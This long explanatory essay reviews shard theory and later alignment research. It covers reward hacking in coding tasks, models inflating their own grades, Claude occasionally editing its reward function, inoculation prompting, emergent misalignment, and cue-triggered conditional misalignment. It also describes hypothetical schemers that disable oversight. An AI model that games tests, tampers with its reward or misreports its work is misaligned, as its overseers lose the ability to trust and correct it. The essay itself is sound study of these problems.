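Byrnes has been trying to fill in that part. He started blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, and the Astera Institute has funded his research since August 2022. In April 2022, before the shard theory sequence began, he was publishing a series on AI that works like a brain. One of the theory's authors acknowledged that it drew heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain and on private conversations with him, and knew of no disagreement with him about neuroscience.

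The two accounts have a lot in common. Byrnes also thinks that people learn their desires through reinforcement, starting from a cortex with random local wiring, and he doesn't think the brain adds up future rewards and picks the action with the largest total. To predict whether someone will take cocaine, he would ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to them, rather than whether the drug would in fact reward them.

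Byrnes and shard theory's defenders differ over what most needs explaining. Byrnes distinguishes two questions: how reward changes an animal's behaviour, and what the animal's brain treats as rewarding. He says that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on the first and practically none directly on the second, partly because knowing that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks is enough for an experiment. Shard theory was also mainly about what reward does. One of its defenders argued that working out how crude rewards lead to human values was more useful than specifying rewards more exactly.

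Byrnes gives priority to the reward function and objects to calling it "crude". He guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. That is far fewer than the millions or billions he would expect for everything an adult likes, but enough to include some intricate social drives.

Byrnes described his main project in his review of 2024 as "reverse-engineering human social instincts", and by the end of that year he had a sketch of how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work in the brain. He then wrote about two drives, as he reports in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025). He connects "Sympathy Reward" with compassion but also with dehumanisation, and "Approval Reward" with enforcing norms and pursuing status. If he is right about Approval Reward, it would supply the kind of reward that shard theory needs to explain socially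 learned values.

Byrnes spent most of 2025 trying to apply such ideas to AI, which he compared to wading through waist-deep mud. He has two plans. The first is to give an AI good desires directly and hope that they last as it learns, which resembles Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds. Byrnes worries that the desires won't survive new knowledge and options. The second is to build something like human social instincts into the AI's reward function. Pope had likewise hoped to copy the process that produces human values. Byrnes's biggest worry about this plan is that the instincts may only work well in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others about as powerful as itself.

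He is much more pessimistic than Pope. He expects brain-like AI to scheme against people once it is powerful enough, unless someone invents new techniques. He also guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach his standard for general intelligence, so he works on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. He admitted in December 2025 that they were still improving.

Byrnes's plan for 2026 was to work out what would happen if an AI had something like human social instincts. He published a new version of his introductory series that January, and a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, treats those drives as a possible starting point for alignment. He still says the problem of writing code that produces good social motives is unsolved.

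In 2022, one of shard theory's defenders asked where friendship-shards come from, given that genes can't point to a friend. Byrnes's research on social drives is a serious attempt at an answer, but it is a separate programme with shared roots, not a continuation of shard theory. It began earlier and has a different central question, and Byrnes's 2025 review doesn't mention shards. His account of social drives doesn't depend on how shards bid or combine, so it could succeed without settling whether people's values are made of shards.

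## Does training on reward make models pursue reward?

In 2022, Turner forecast that reinforcement learning would not produce networks that mainly want reward. AI companies have since used reinforcement learning extensively to train language models, and the models often cheat. Some readers concluded that Turner had been wrong. He drafted a post conceding that part of his forecast had failed, but then decided that the forecast had been about something other than cheating.

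His defence depends on distinguishing three possible results of training. Suppose a model gets a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training might give it a habit of checking its work, because checking has tended to come before reward. It might learn to exploit a flaw in the scorer by writing programs that recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers without solving the problem. Or it might come to pursue reward itself, in which case it would skip writing the program if it could change the reward value stored in the computer's memory. These are hard to tell apart during training, since all three can lead to passed tests.

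| Possible result of training | What shard theory leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shapes the model's habits | It always does, and the habits depend on how the model reached an answer as well as on the answer | The same rewarded answers produce the same habits, however the model reached them |
| The model exploits a flawed scorer | It will if it has hit on the exploit and received reward for it, mostly in similar situations | It finds new exploits in unfamiliar situations without any such history |
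| The model wants reward as such | At most as a secondary value | It reliably gives up the task to get the reward |

People use "reward hacking" to mean more than one thing. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes cases where training strengthens bad behaviour because that behaviour scores well from cases where a model cheats on a task described in the prompt. The two often occur together but need different remedies. A developer might fix the scorer completely and still get a model that cheats, and Team Shard produced such a model on purpose.

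### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Turner suggested that perfectly accurate labels might still produce bad behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave the model coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might list 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails such a test, so a program can pass every test only if it includes a special case for the wrong one.

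The team first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It special-cased 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only the honest ones, checking them with a second language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples after deleting the encouragement to cheat from the prompt, a procedure they call re-contextualization.

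The retrained model cheated significantly more than the original, even though the training data contained no cheating and the new test problems were the same kind as the training problems. When the team trained on the same examples but left the encouragement in the prompt, cheating went down.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In the example about the smallest number, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests but then wrote the correct function. Training on these examples with the encouragement deleted taught the model to reason this way without being told to.

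The same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot before the training. This makes sense if the honest programs reduce cheating while the reasoning increases it, because a model that already reasons about cheating has less to learn from the reasoning. In every model, deleting the encouragement led to more cheating than leaving it in.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on their honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that were all cheats. One reader fairly objected that the ordinary training kept the encouragement to cheat in the prompt, so it partly taught the model to cheat when told to. The team doesn't think its mechanism explains why frontier models cheat today, and it confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

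The post doesn't argue from shard theory, but Turner did in a comment below it. He called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, and gave himself and Pope credit for it. He had withdrawn that wording of the idea in November 2022 as not generally true. He admitted that his prediction had been less precise than the result, but said that thinking about reward this way had led him to encourage the experiment.

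Oliver Daniels, another commenter, replied that people had discussed models getting high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. He thought shard theory's real contributions were its emphasis on the path of training and on messy heuristics. Someone else said that anyone who thought about how policy-gradient methods work would expect such a result, and that the good parts of shard theory mostly explained those methods to the safety community. That commenter thought the explanation was needed and deserves credit.

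A more damaging objection to Turner's interpretation is that the training made the model imitate the written reasoning along with the program. A model trained to write about passing tests naturally writes about it more. Turner's 2022 claim was about computations inside the network, which training doesn't copy. An update makes a given output more likely through whatever change to the weights is easiest, and that change could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the output. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test Turner's claim separately. One reader guessed that the effect would mostly vanish, and Azarbal agreed that the experiment was worth doing.

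So the experiment supports the expectation in the first row of the table, but not shards in particular. It also didn't use reward in the strict sense, because the team selected honest examples and trained the model to imitate them. Another commenter suggested following this training with ordinary reinforcement learning, always discarding the cheats, to see whether the habit survives. This extension would be more informative about shard theory, because a surviving habit would support the theory's claim that values depend heavily on the path of training.

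Penalising suspicious reasoning as well as bad answers might teach a model to hide its reasons instead of changing them. Azarbal was wary of this obvious remedy because researchers widely regard it as a forbidden technique. Penalising only the answers may not avoid the problem either, judging by the title of another paper Turner and Cloud list from their group, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

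### Asking for bad behaviour during training

If deleting an encouragement to cheat from the training prompts makes a model cheat more, adding one should make it cheat less. Wichers, Ebtekar, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. Their method leaves bad answers in the training data unchanged but rewrites the prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. People then use the trained model with normal prompts.

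In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 2 7B, an open model from Alibaba, on programs that all cheated by printing the answer to the one visible test. When the training prompts were ordinary, the model learned to cheat. When they asked for code that worked only on the visible test, it cheated less afterward and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four prompts tested, it did better than before training, probably because it still learned to write code and follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

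The team found similar effects for three other kinds of unwanted behaviour. They also measured whether the prompts that brought out a behaviour most strongly before training were the ones that best prevented the model from learning it:

| Model | Behaviour the data taught | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Programs that pass only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher ratings for restaurant reviews that mention ambience | 0.90 |
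| Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Insulting replies to Reddit posts | 0.69 |

The formula from the juice example suggests why. An update raises the chosen action's score by the reward times one minus that action's probability, and imitating an example works the same way with a reward of 1. If a model would cheat 10% of the time under an ordinary prompt, imitating a cheat raises that action's score by 0.9. If the prompt asks for cheating and the probability is already 90%, the score rises by only 0.1, so training changes the model less. This is a simplification, since before training, one of the best prompts for Mixtral produced no cheating, and none of the prompts made Qwen cheat on the coding task.

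The method can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. For no obvious reason, telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct.

The results show that the same answers can teach different habits, depending on the prompt. This is consistent with shard theory, which holds that learning depends on context. But the arithmetic above doesn't require shards, and Wichers and colleagues explain their coding result without them. They studied only imitation of examples, but proposed extending the method to reinforcement learning by letting a model answer an ordinary prompt and then changing the prompt before the update. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* describes how Azarbal's project with Turner and Cloud used such changes of context against cheating.

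However, a model can learn a bad habit without showing it. Another paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists with its own research, tested models trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious in general, but the prompts used in training had called these models malicious and evil, and afterwards they behaved well when given no special instructions. Telling them they were evil easily brought out the malice. Telling them they wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it out to some degree.

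This looks a lot like a shard, because the tendency is present but active only in some contexts. But any flexible learner might also pick up this pattern from data in which malice always came with a certain kind of prompt. To favour shard theory, the finding would have to include something about the contexts that this simpler explanation can't account for. One candidate is that a prompt about secure code brought out malice, which nobody intended it to do, but this may have happened only because the training was also about writing code.

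A hidden habit is more of a concern if it can spread to other behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking learned in production reinforcement learning led to "emergent misalignment", in which one kind of bad behaviour leads to others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites their study, warns that common remedies can hide such misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

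Anthropic's finding supports the general idea that reward builds dispositions. It fits poorly with the view that models simply pursue reward, because a pure reward-seeker would have no reason to misbehave where doing so earns no reward. But it doesn't particularly favour shard theory, which doesn't predict how far cheating at code should spread. Most explanations of the spread refer to the model's character instead.

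### Models that grade themselves

A more direct way to study whether models pursue reward is to let them set their own reward, as *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) did with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that determines one's reward. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking ordinary rewards such as food.

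Africa and Ting first prove that wireheading is the best policy under certain conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always manipulate the measurement to get 1, and honest work earns at most *r* on average, which is less than 1. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is also less than 1. Then:

- manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- one step of honest work, followed by the best possible policy, is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ)

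If honest work earns at most *r*, manipulation earns at least 1 − *r* more, however much the agent cares about the future. For example, if *r* is 0.6, the difference is at least 0.4. Turner could accept this proof, because it is about which policy earns the most reward, while his claim was about what networks learn.

In the experiment, the models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news stories in one sentence. In some runs, the reward came from an outside score. In others, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the rest, the model's own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers.

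When Llama's grades for its own summaries were the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from outside, the outside score was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Part of the 0.55 may arise because a good summary in different words can get a low outside score, which measures overlap with a reference summary. For film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when the grades determined the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise.

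These models learned to exploit the scorer, but not necessarily because they wanted reward. In Africa and Ting's setup, REINFORCE compares each reward with a running average. If the average is 0.7, a grade of 1.0 counts as +0.3 and a grade of 0.5 as −0.2. High grades therefore become more likely whether or not the model knows what they do. A high grade also makes the summary before it more likely, whether that summary was good or bad, which may be why Llama's summaries were so poor.

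Turner's test for a reward optimizer requires a model to choose between reward and the task. Africa and Ting's models never faced that choice, because they could do the task well and still give themselves full marks. Mistral came close to doing both in arithmetic, where it got about 75% of the answers right and also inflated its grades. A better test would tell the trained model that somebody else's score now sets the reward. If it still gave itself full marks, this would suggest that it was doing so out of habit.

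The study therefore fits shard theory and most other accounts of reinforcement learning. Africa and Ting cite neither Turner nor shard theory. They worry that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether a company deploys them, even when the grades have no effect on reward.

### Turner's revised forecast

Turner defended his original claim in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He points out that a well-known 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" both for pursuing the reward signal itself and for finding unintended ways to complete a task. He argues that practically all the reward hacking researchers have seen is the second kind, and that his original essay was only about the first.

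Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually nudged Claude towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. He would have predicted such a low rate. But a model that cared about reward might also have left the function alone because it didn't think of changing it, or because other training had taught it not to.

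Turner also concedes that a model could pursue reward without tampering with anything, and that nobody can reliably tell why a model acts as it does. A model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive. If a model writes that a step will bring a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It may also want the reward, either for some further purpose or for its own sake.

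*Honesty to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study, makes the evidence less reassuring. Earlier researchers had seen extreme cheating, such as a model editing its own reward function, after training models on a series of tasks that were easy to game. This study found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller OpenAI models could cheat without that training, by reflecting repeatedly on their attempts. No new reward had strengthened those particular exploits. A shard theorist could answer that earlier training had built a general habit of trying to satisfy feedback, but such a general habit is already fairly close to pursuing the score. The study also counts editing one's own reward function as "specification gaming", a term Turner uses only for behaviour his forecast did not cover.

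Frontier models attend to how their work will be scored, and some tamper with the code that tests it. One commenter on Turner's essay said models like OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task" in a weak sense, and that they try odd new methods training never explicitly rewarded. Solving the task here means something closer to what is rewarded than to what people intended. The commenter didn't think o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thought more training could at least partly turn capable models into "fitness-seekers", which would be dangerous for much the same reasons as true reward optimizers.

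Another reader asked why the distinction mattered, since a deployed model presumably has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied that developers confident that a model pursues reward should worry less about it acquiring some other goal and more about securing the reward function. Models may also keep learning after release, in which case there would be a signal to overwrite.

It isn't always easy to tell whether a model has tampered with its reward. One reader described a model that was asked to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to return zero. This looks like reward tampering, but another commenter treated the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. That answer is consistent, but Turner's forecast then covers only a narrow kind of behaviour.

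Turner has become less confident about the forecast. In 2022, he argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, and that a system wouldn't know about reward that early. He now says he hadn't understood that language models already know what reward is when they start reinforcement learning. By shard theory's own logic, if a model thinks about reward and acts on those thoughts, reward can strengthen them into a shard that seeks reward.

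He gives two more reasons for the change. One is that models have been trained on text that describes clever AIs as always trying to get their reward, and may do the same once they think of themselves as clever AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer on its own, and has stated what would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show a system that, when it must choose between getting the reward and doing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without having been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal. He has made a separate prediction with a stricter test, which also requires evidence that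 the behaviour didn't come from stories about misbehaving AIs, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

These criteria are much clearer than anything in the 2022 essays. But they require the system to interfere with the reward signal, and Turner accepts that a model could pursue reward without doing so. A fitness-seeker that cheated on every task for the sake of its score would not count against his prediction. Interference is also weak evidence that a model wants reward. Pope remarked in 2022 that an AI might take control of its reward button just to stop people from changing its values.

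### When models understand reward

The forecast may be right about current models and still fail for more capable ones. The forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* opened with the suggestion that models' written reasoning made it a good time to re-examine Chan's nine theses. One participant replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, including that they are not maximisers and don't treat reward as their target. But the participant thought the theory described animals better than adult people, and expected it to fail as AI becomes more intelligent and reflective.

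According to this argument, current networks respond to things that happened to accompany reward. A smarter network will form a correct, abstract concept of reward and can then pursue it. Some people already come close to doing this when they look for fun or excitement in general. A system that thinks about its own conflicting motives may also become more coherent, until it effectively maximises whichever goal won.

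The participant who had opened the discussion wasn't sure this was a criticism. According to Chan's summary, agentic shards taking control is already part of shard theory, so the theory may describe only a stage that minds pass through. If so, it would be useful until that stage ended, and the participant suggested that delaying its end might be a safety strategy.

Byrnes's work gives the objection more weight because he accepts so much of shard theory. Turner says Byrnes was perhaps the only other person who thought about reward the same way before 2022. Yet Byrnes worries that an AI's good desires may not last as it learns. Someone can therefore agree that reward shapes an AI's desires and still expect those desires to change once the AI can think about them.

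Whether a model pursues reward also depends on the kind of learning algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program like AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves for those most likely to win, aims at what its reward measures. Turner limited his essay to methods without such planning, and suggested that the important factor is probably how much of a system's computation is search while it runs. Language models that compare several plans before acting may be moving toward this kind of search, even if they are trained with the kind of algorithm his essay covers.

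Training on a broad range of tasks adds to the worry that models will pursue reward, as Chan had argued, and Turner allowed for something similar in his 2022 essay. Thoughts about reward might be reinforced by tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, while each task reinforces its own skills only in a narrow context.

The best reply is that understanding reward is different from wanting it. People can learn how the brain's reward system works without wanting an electrode in it. When they reflect on what to do with their lives, they use the values they already have. A model that cares about its tasks, like the rubbish-collecting AI in Turner's example, would have reason not to become a reward-seeker, and more reflection would make that reason clearer. Intelligence would therefore lead a model to seek reward only if it was already inclined to.

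A commenter on Turner's later essay was unconvinced by the comparison with people. The commenter thought that many people would try wireheading if they could do it reliably, and that most avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward in the long run. But many people make sacrifices for children or causes that will outlive them, which is hard to explain if reflection always leads people to seek reward.

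The dispute then depends on whether training inclines models towards reward in the first place. The reply on this point is weaker than it was in 2022, because language models start out with thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner's forecast still fits the behaviour of the models he discusses, but he has given up one of his main reasons for expecting it to hold for later models.

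## Do newer accounts of model character replace shard theory?

Newer accounts of what motivates AI begin with reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, a case Turner had not yet analysed in 2022. Several explain a model's behaviour by the persona it enacts. They gained support from an experiment in which a model trained to write bad code also began to praise Nazis.

### Bad code and bank robbery

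In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model also lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. When a user needed money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

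In the experiment most relevant to shard theory, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it. Before the training, o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, but afterwards it sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy" persona.

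The effect also appears in smaller models that anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. The models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% after training on sound answers in the same fields.

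### Which character would write this?

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic explain emergent misalignment with an idea they say others had first. In their account, a language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training. To predict what someone in a story will do next, the model needs some representation of that person's beliefs and desires, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

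Developers then post-train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. Each example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that request. The Assistant's traits largely determine what the system does in situations that training never covered. If the account is right, a model's motives are mostly those of a character that pre-training made available and post-training selected and refined.

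Marks and colleagues compare this to weighing evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being competent and well-meaning, then gets an example in which the Assistant plants security flaws in code.

| Kind of character | Confidence before | Chance of planting a flaw | After one flaw | After three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
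| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 1% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 18% | 75% |

Carelessness is the best explanation after one flaw, but malice becomes the best explanation after three because a malicious programmer plants flaws more consistently. A malicious character would also do other harmful things, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond code. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the percentages would not change. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting this way, comparing it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

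A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but badly trained, so the account would also have seemed to succeed if the model had stayed harmless outside code. In the table, the objection amounts to raising the careless programmer's chance of introducing a flaw. If that chance were 60%, the same as the malicious programmer's, the probability of malice would never rise above about 10%, however many flaws were in the training data.

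One of the post's authors replied that the training data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. The critic disagreed. Some of the examples change a file's permissions so that anybody can alter it, and the critic found this harder to excuse than other flaws but said that people sometimes do it to get rid of error messages. The author then estimated that about a sixth of the examples make this change without being asked to. They disagreed about how often people with different motives write such code, which neither had measured.

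The persona account does better with another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered as though it were living in the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states. The critic admitted it would be hard to present the opposite result as a success for the account. But neither experiment started from a prediction of the persona account. The author who replied said emergent misalignment had persuaded him and others to take personas more seriously, and that he had not started with the theory and then looked for evidence.

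Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain everything. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, the model would plan to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the underlying model usually gave about even odds in such tests. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. Those preferences may have spread to other characters, or the network itself may have acquired preferences.

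They also describe a "router", a simple mechanism that learns in post-training to choose among characters. For example, a system trained to keep users engaged might switch characters whenever the user seemed likely to get bored. The system would then have a drive towards engagement even if none of its characters cared about engagement. This is close to shard theory, because the router would be an influence that is learned through reward and depends on context.

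### Traits inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activity into 2.1 million features, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad training. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

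Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training gives a model many personas, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad persona because this makes those answers more probable. The persona's many other behaviours then appear as well. This is the persona selection account at the level of the network, though Wang and colleagues wrote theirs first.

Persona vectors give researchers a more general tool for studying character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes the method. A researcher describes a trait in plain words, such as "evil". An automatic procedure then collects the network's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and averages each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages. Researchers can use it like any other steering vector, or to monitor whether the model's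 character is drifting.

The vectors alone don't show where a trait came from, but some findings about them suggest that training makes use of what was already in the model. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts and training data can both change a model's character by moving it along the same vector. The vector for "evil" also breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on examples of those things in the pre-training text.

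These findings are about traits, which are narrower than characters. No single feature explains the misaligned models in Wang and colleagues' study either. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about gaining control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Several of the ten features related to sarcasm. Vetter and colleagues found three features in one model that each produced a different kind of misbehaviour: fantasies of world domination, moralising about gender roles, and political rallying cries. All of this is consistent with shard theory, which also divides a mind into several tendencies.

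Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training on the same material did after a language model had turned it into requests and answers. They conclude that the format of the answers or a model's style of writing must matter. Marks and colleagues could reply that an answer in the Assistant's voice is evidence of what the Assistant is like, while a story about a villain is not. Shard theory would also predict a difference, because the two kinds of training strengthen behaviour in different situations.

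### Motives that survive selection

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* starts from "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside an AI that could drive its behaviour, rather than from characters or any particular kind of mechanism. Training keeps some patterns and discards others. Under the behavioral selection model, the patterns most likely to have influence once people are using the AI are those that acted, during training, in ways that caused training to keep them.

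Very different motives can pass this test. Suppose an AI can pass a coding test by typing in the expected answers. The post's three main types of pattern would all do so, for different reasons:

| Pattern | Why it cheats on the test | What to expect after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or wants training to select it | It looks for new ways to get what it wants, perhaps including manipulation |
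| Schemer | It wants to reach deployment, where it can gain power for some long-term goal | It may disable oversight or influence the goals of later models |
| Kludge | It wants several things that went with success in training, such as passing tests and pleasing users | It keeps its habits but is unlikely to pursue strategies unlike any it has used |

A kludge closely resembles a collection of shards. Both consist of motives aimed at things that tended to come before reward, and neither has to include a desire for reward itself. Shard theory treats this as the normal outcome of reinforcement, whereas the behavioral selection model treats it as one of several outcomes consistent with the same behaviour in training. The model's reasoning is similar to the argument from selection that Turner resisted in 2022. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody claims to know which pattern of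 motives training will produce.

The post presents reasoning but no experiments. Its author says the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". Critics found the same gap in shard theory. The author also says that culture strongly shapes human motives, and expects AI motives to change after release once AIs can remember more and communicate better with one another.

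### Shards and personas compared

The three accounts give different answers to the same questions:

| Question | Shard theory | Persona selection model | Behavioral selection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the basic unit? | A learned influence, active in some contexts | A whole character, the Assistant | Any pattern that drives behaviour |
| Where do motives come from? | Reward builds them, using concepts the learner already has | Pre-training supplies characters, and post-training selects and refines one | Any source, provided training keeps the result |
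| How far does a trained tendency spread? | It is strongest in situations like those that led to reward | To whatever else such a character would do | It depends on the motive: a schemer's plans reach much further than a kludge's habits |

The evidence from language models favours the persona account of where motives come from. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training text and still found the features that controlled the misaligned models. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. They also describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network with helpful, professional characters at one end. This axis exists before post-training, so developers seem to be choosing a position within a range of characters the model has already learned. Pope had likewise given prediction a bigger role than reward, but the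 2022 essays didn't work out what this meant for a language model's values.

The evidence for the persona account may be biased in its favour. Marks and colleagues admit that features a network reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, so researchers may be missing the new ones. Small language models also seem to gain new abilities when fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles, which is evidence that post-training can teach new things.

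Shard theory and the newer accounts differ less in their basic unit than they seem to. Emotional conversations can push a model along the Assistant Axis, away from its usual character. A character that changes with the conversation is something like a set of traits that different contexts strengthen or weaken. Marks and colleagues list "What, precisely, is a persona?" as an open question, and Chan raised the same problem with shards in 2022.

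### Does emergent misalignment refute shard theory?

If a shard is active only in situations like those that led to reward, then rewarding a model for bad code should make it more likely to write bad code when someone asks for code, but not to advise someone to rob a bank. Emergent misalignment therefore refutes this literal reading of shard theory.

However, Pope and Turner didn't hold the literal reading. In their example, the baby's grasping reflex grows into a habit of seeking juice wherever it is, because shards mostly guide behaviour using concepts in the world model (Chan's second thesis). A language model has concepts such as malice and deceit before fine-tuning. If training strengthens computations that represent harming the person who asked, the resulting shard could be active whenever there is a person to harm. The toxic persona feature looks like such a concept, since it existed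 before the fine-tuning, grew stronger during it, and affects behaviour on many subjects.

This is a fair reply, but it shows how little the theory predicted. Shard theory has no rule for which concept a shard will attach to, so it would also have fitted the result if the training had instead strengthened a concept as narrow as "code with a flaw in it". The persona selection model at least has a rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would give this answer. People can apply the rule and still disagree, as the dispute about careless programmers shows, but they have a specific question to argue about.

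Another difficulty is that most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples, while shard theory is about reward. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment is a closer test. They rewarded wrong answers in both the ordinary o3-mini and a version without safety training, and the version without it became much more misaligned. In their imitation experiments with GPT-4o, safety training had made no meaningful difference. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. Shard theory implies this, because reward can only strengthen what the learner does. But any correct description of reinforcement learning implies it too, so shard theory deserves only limited credit.

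The best evidence for the contextual side of shard theory comes from *Conditional misalignment*. Its experiments mixed bad training data with good data, or followed one with the other, as would probably happen in practice. The models then looked safe on ordinary questions. But they often misbehaved when the question contained a cue from the bad data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python code. The table shows how often their answers were misaligned:

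| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

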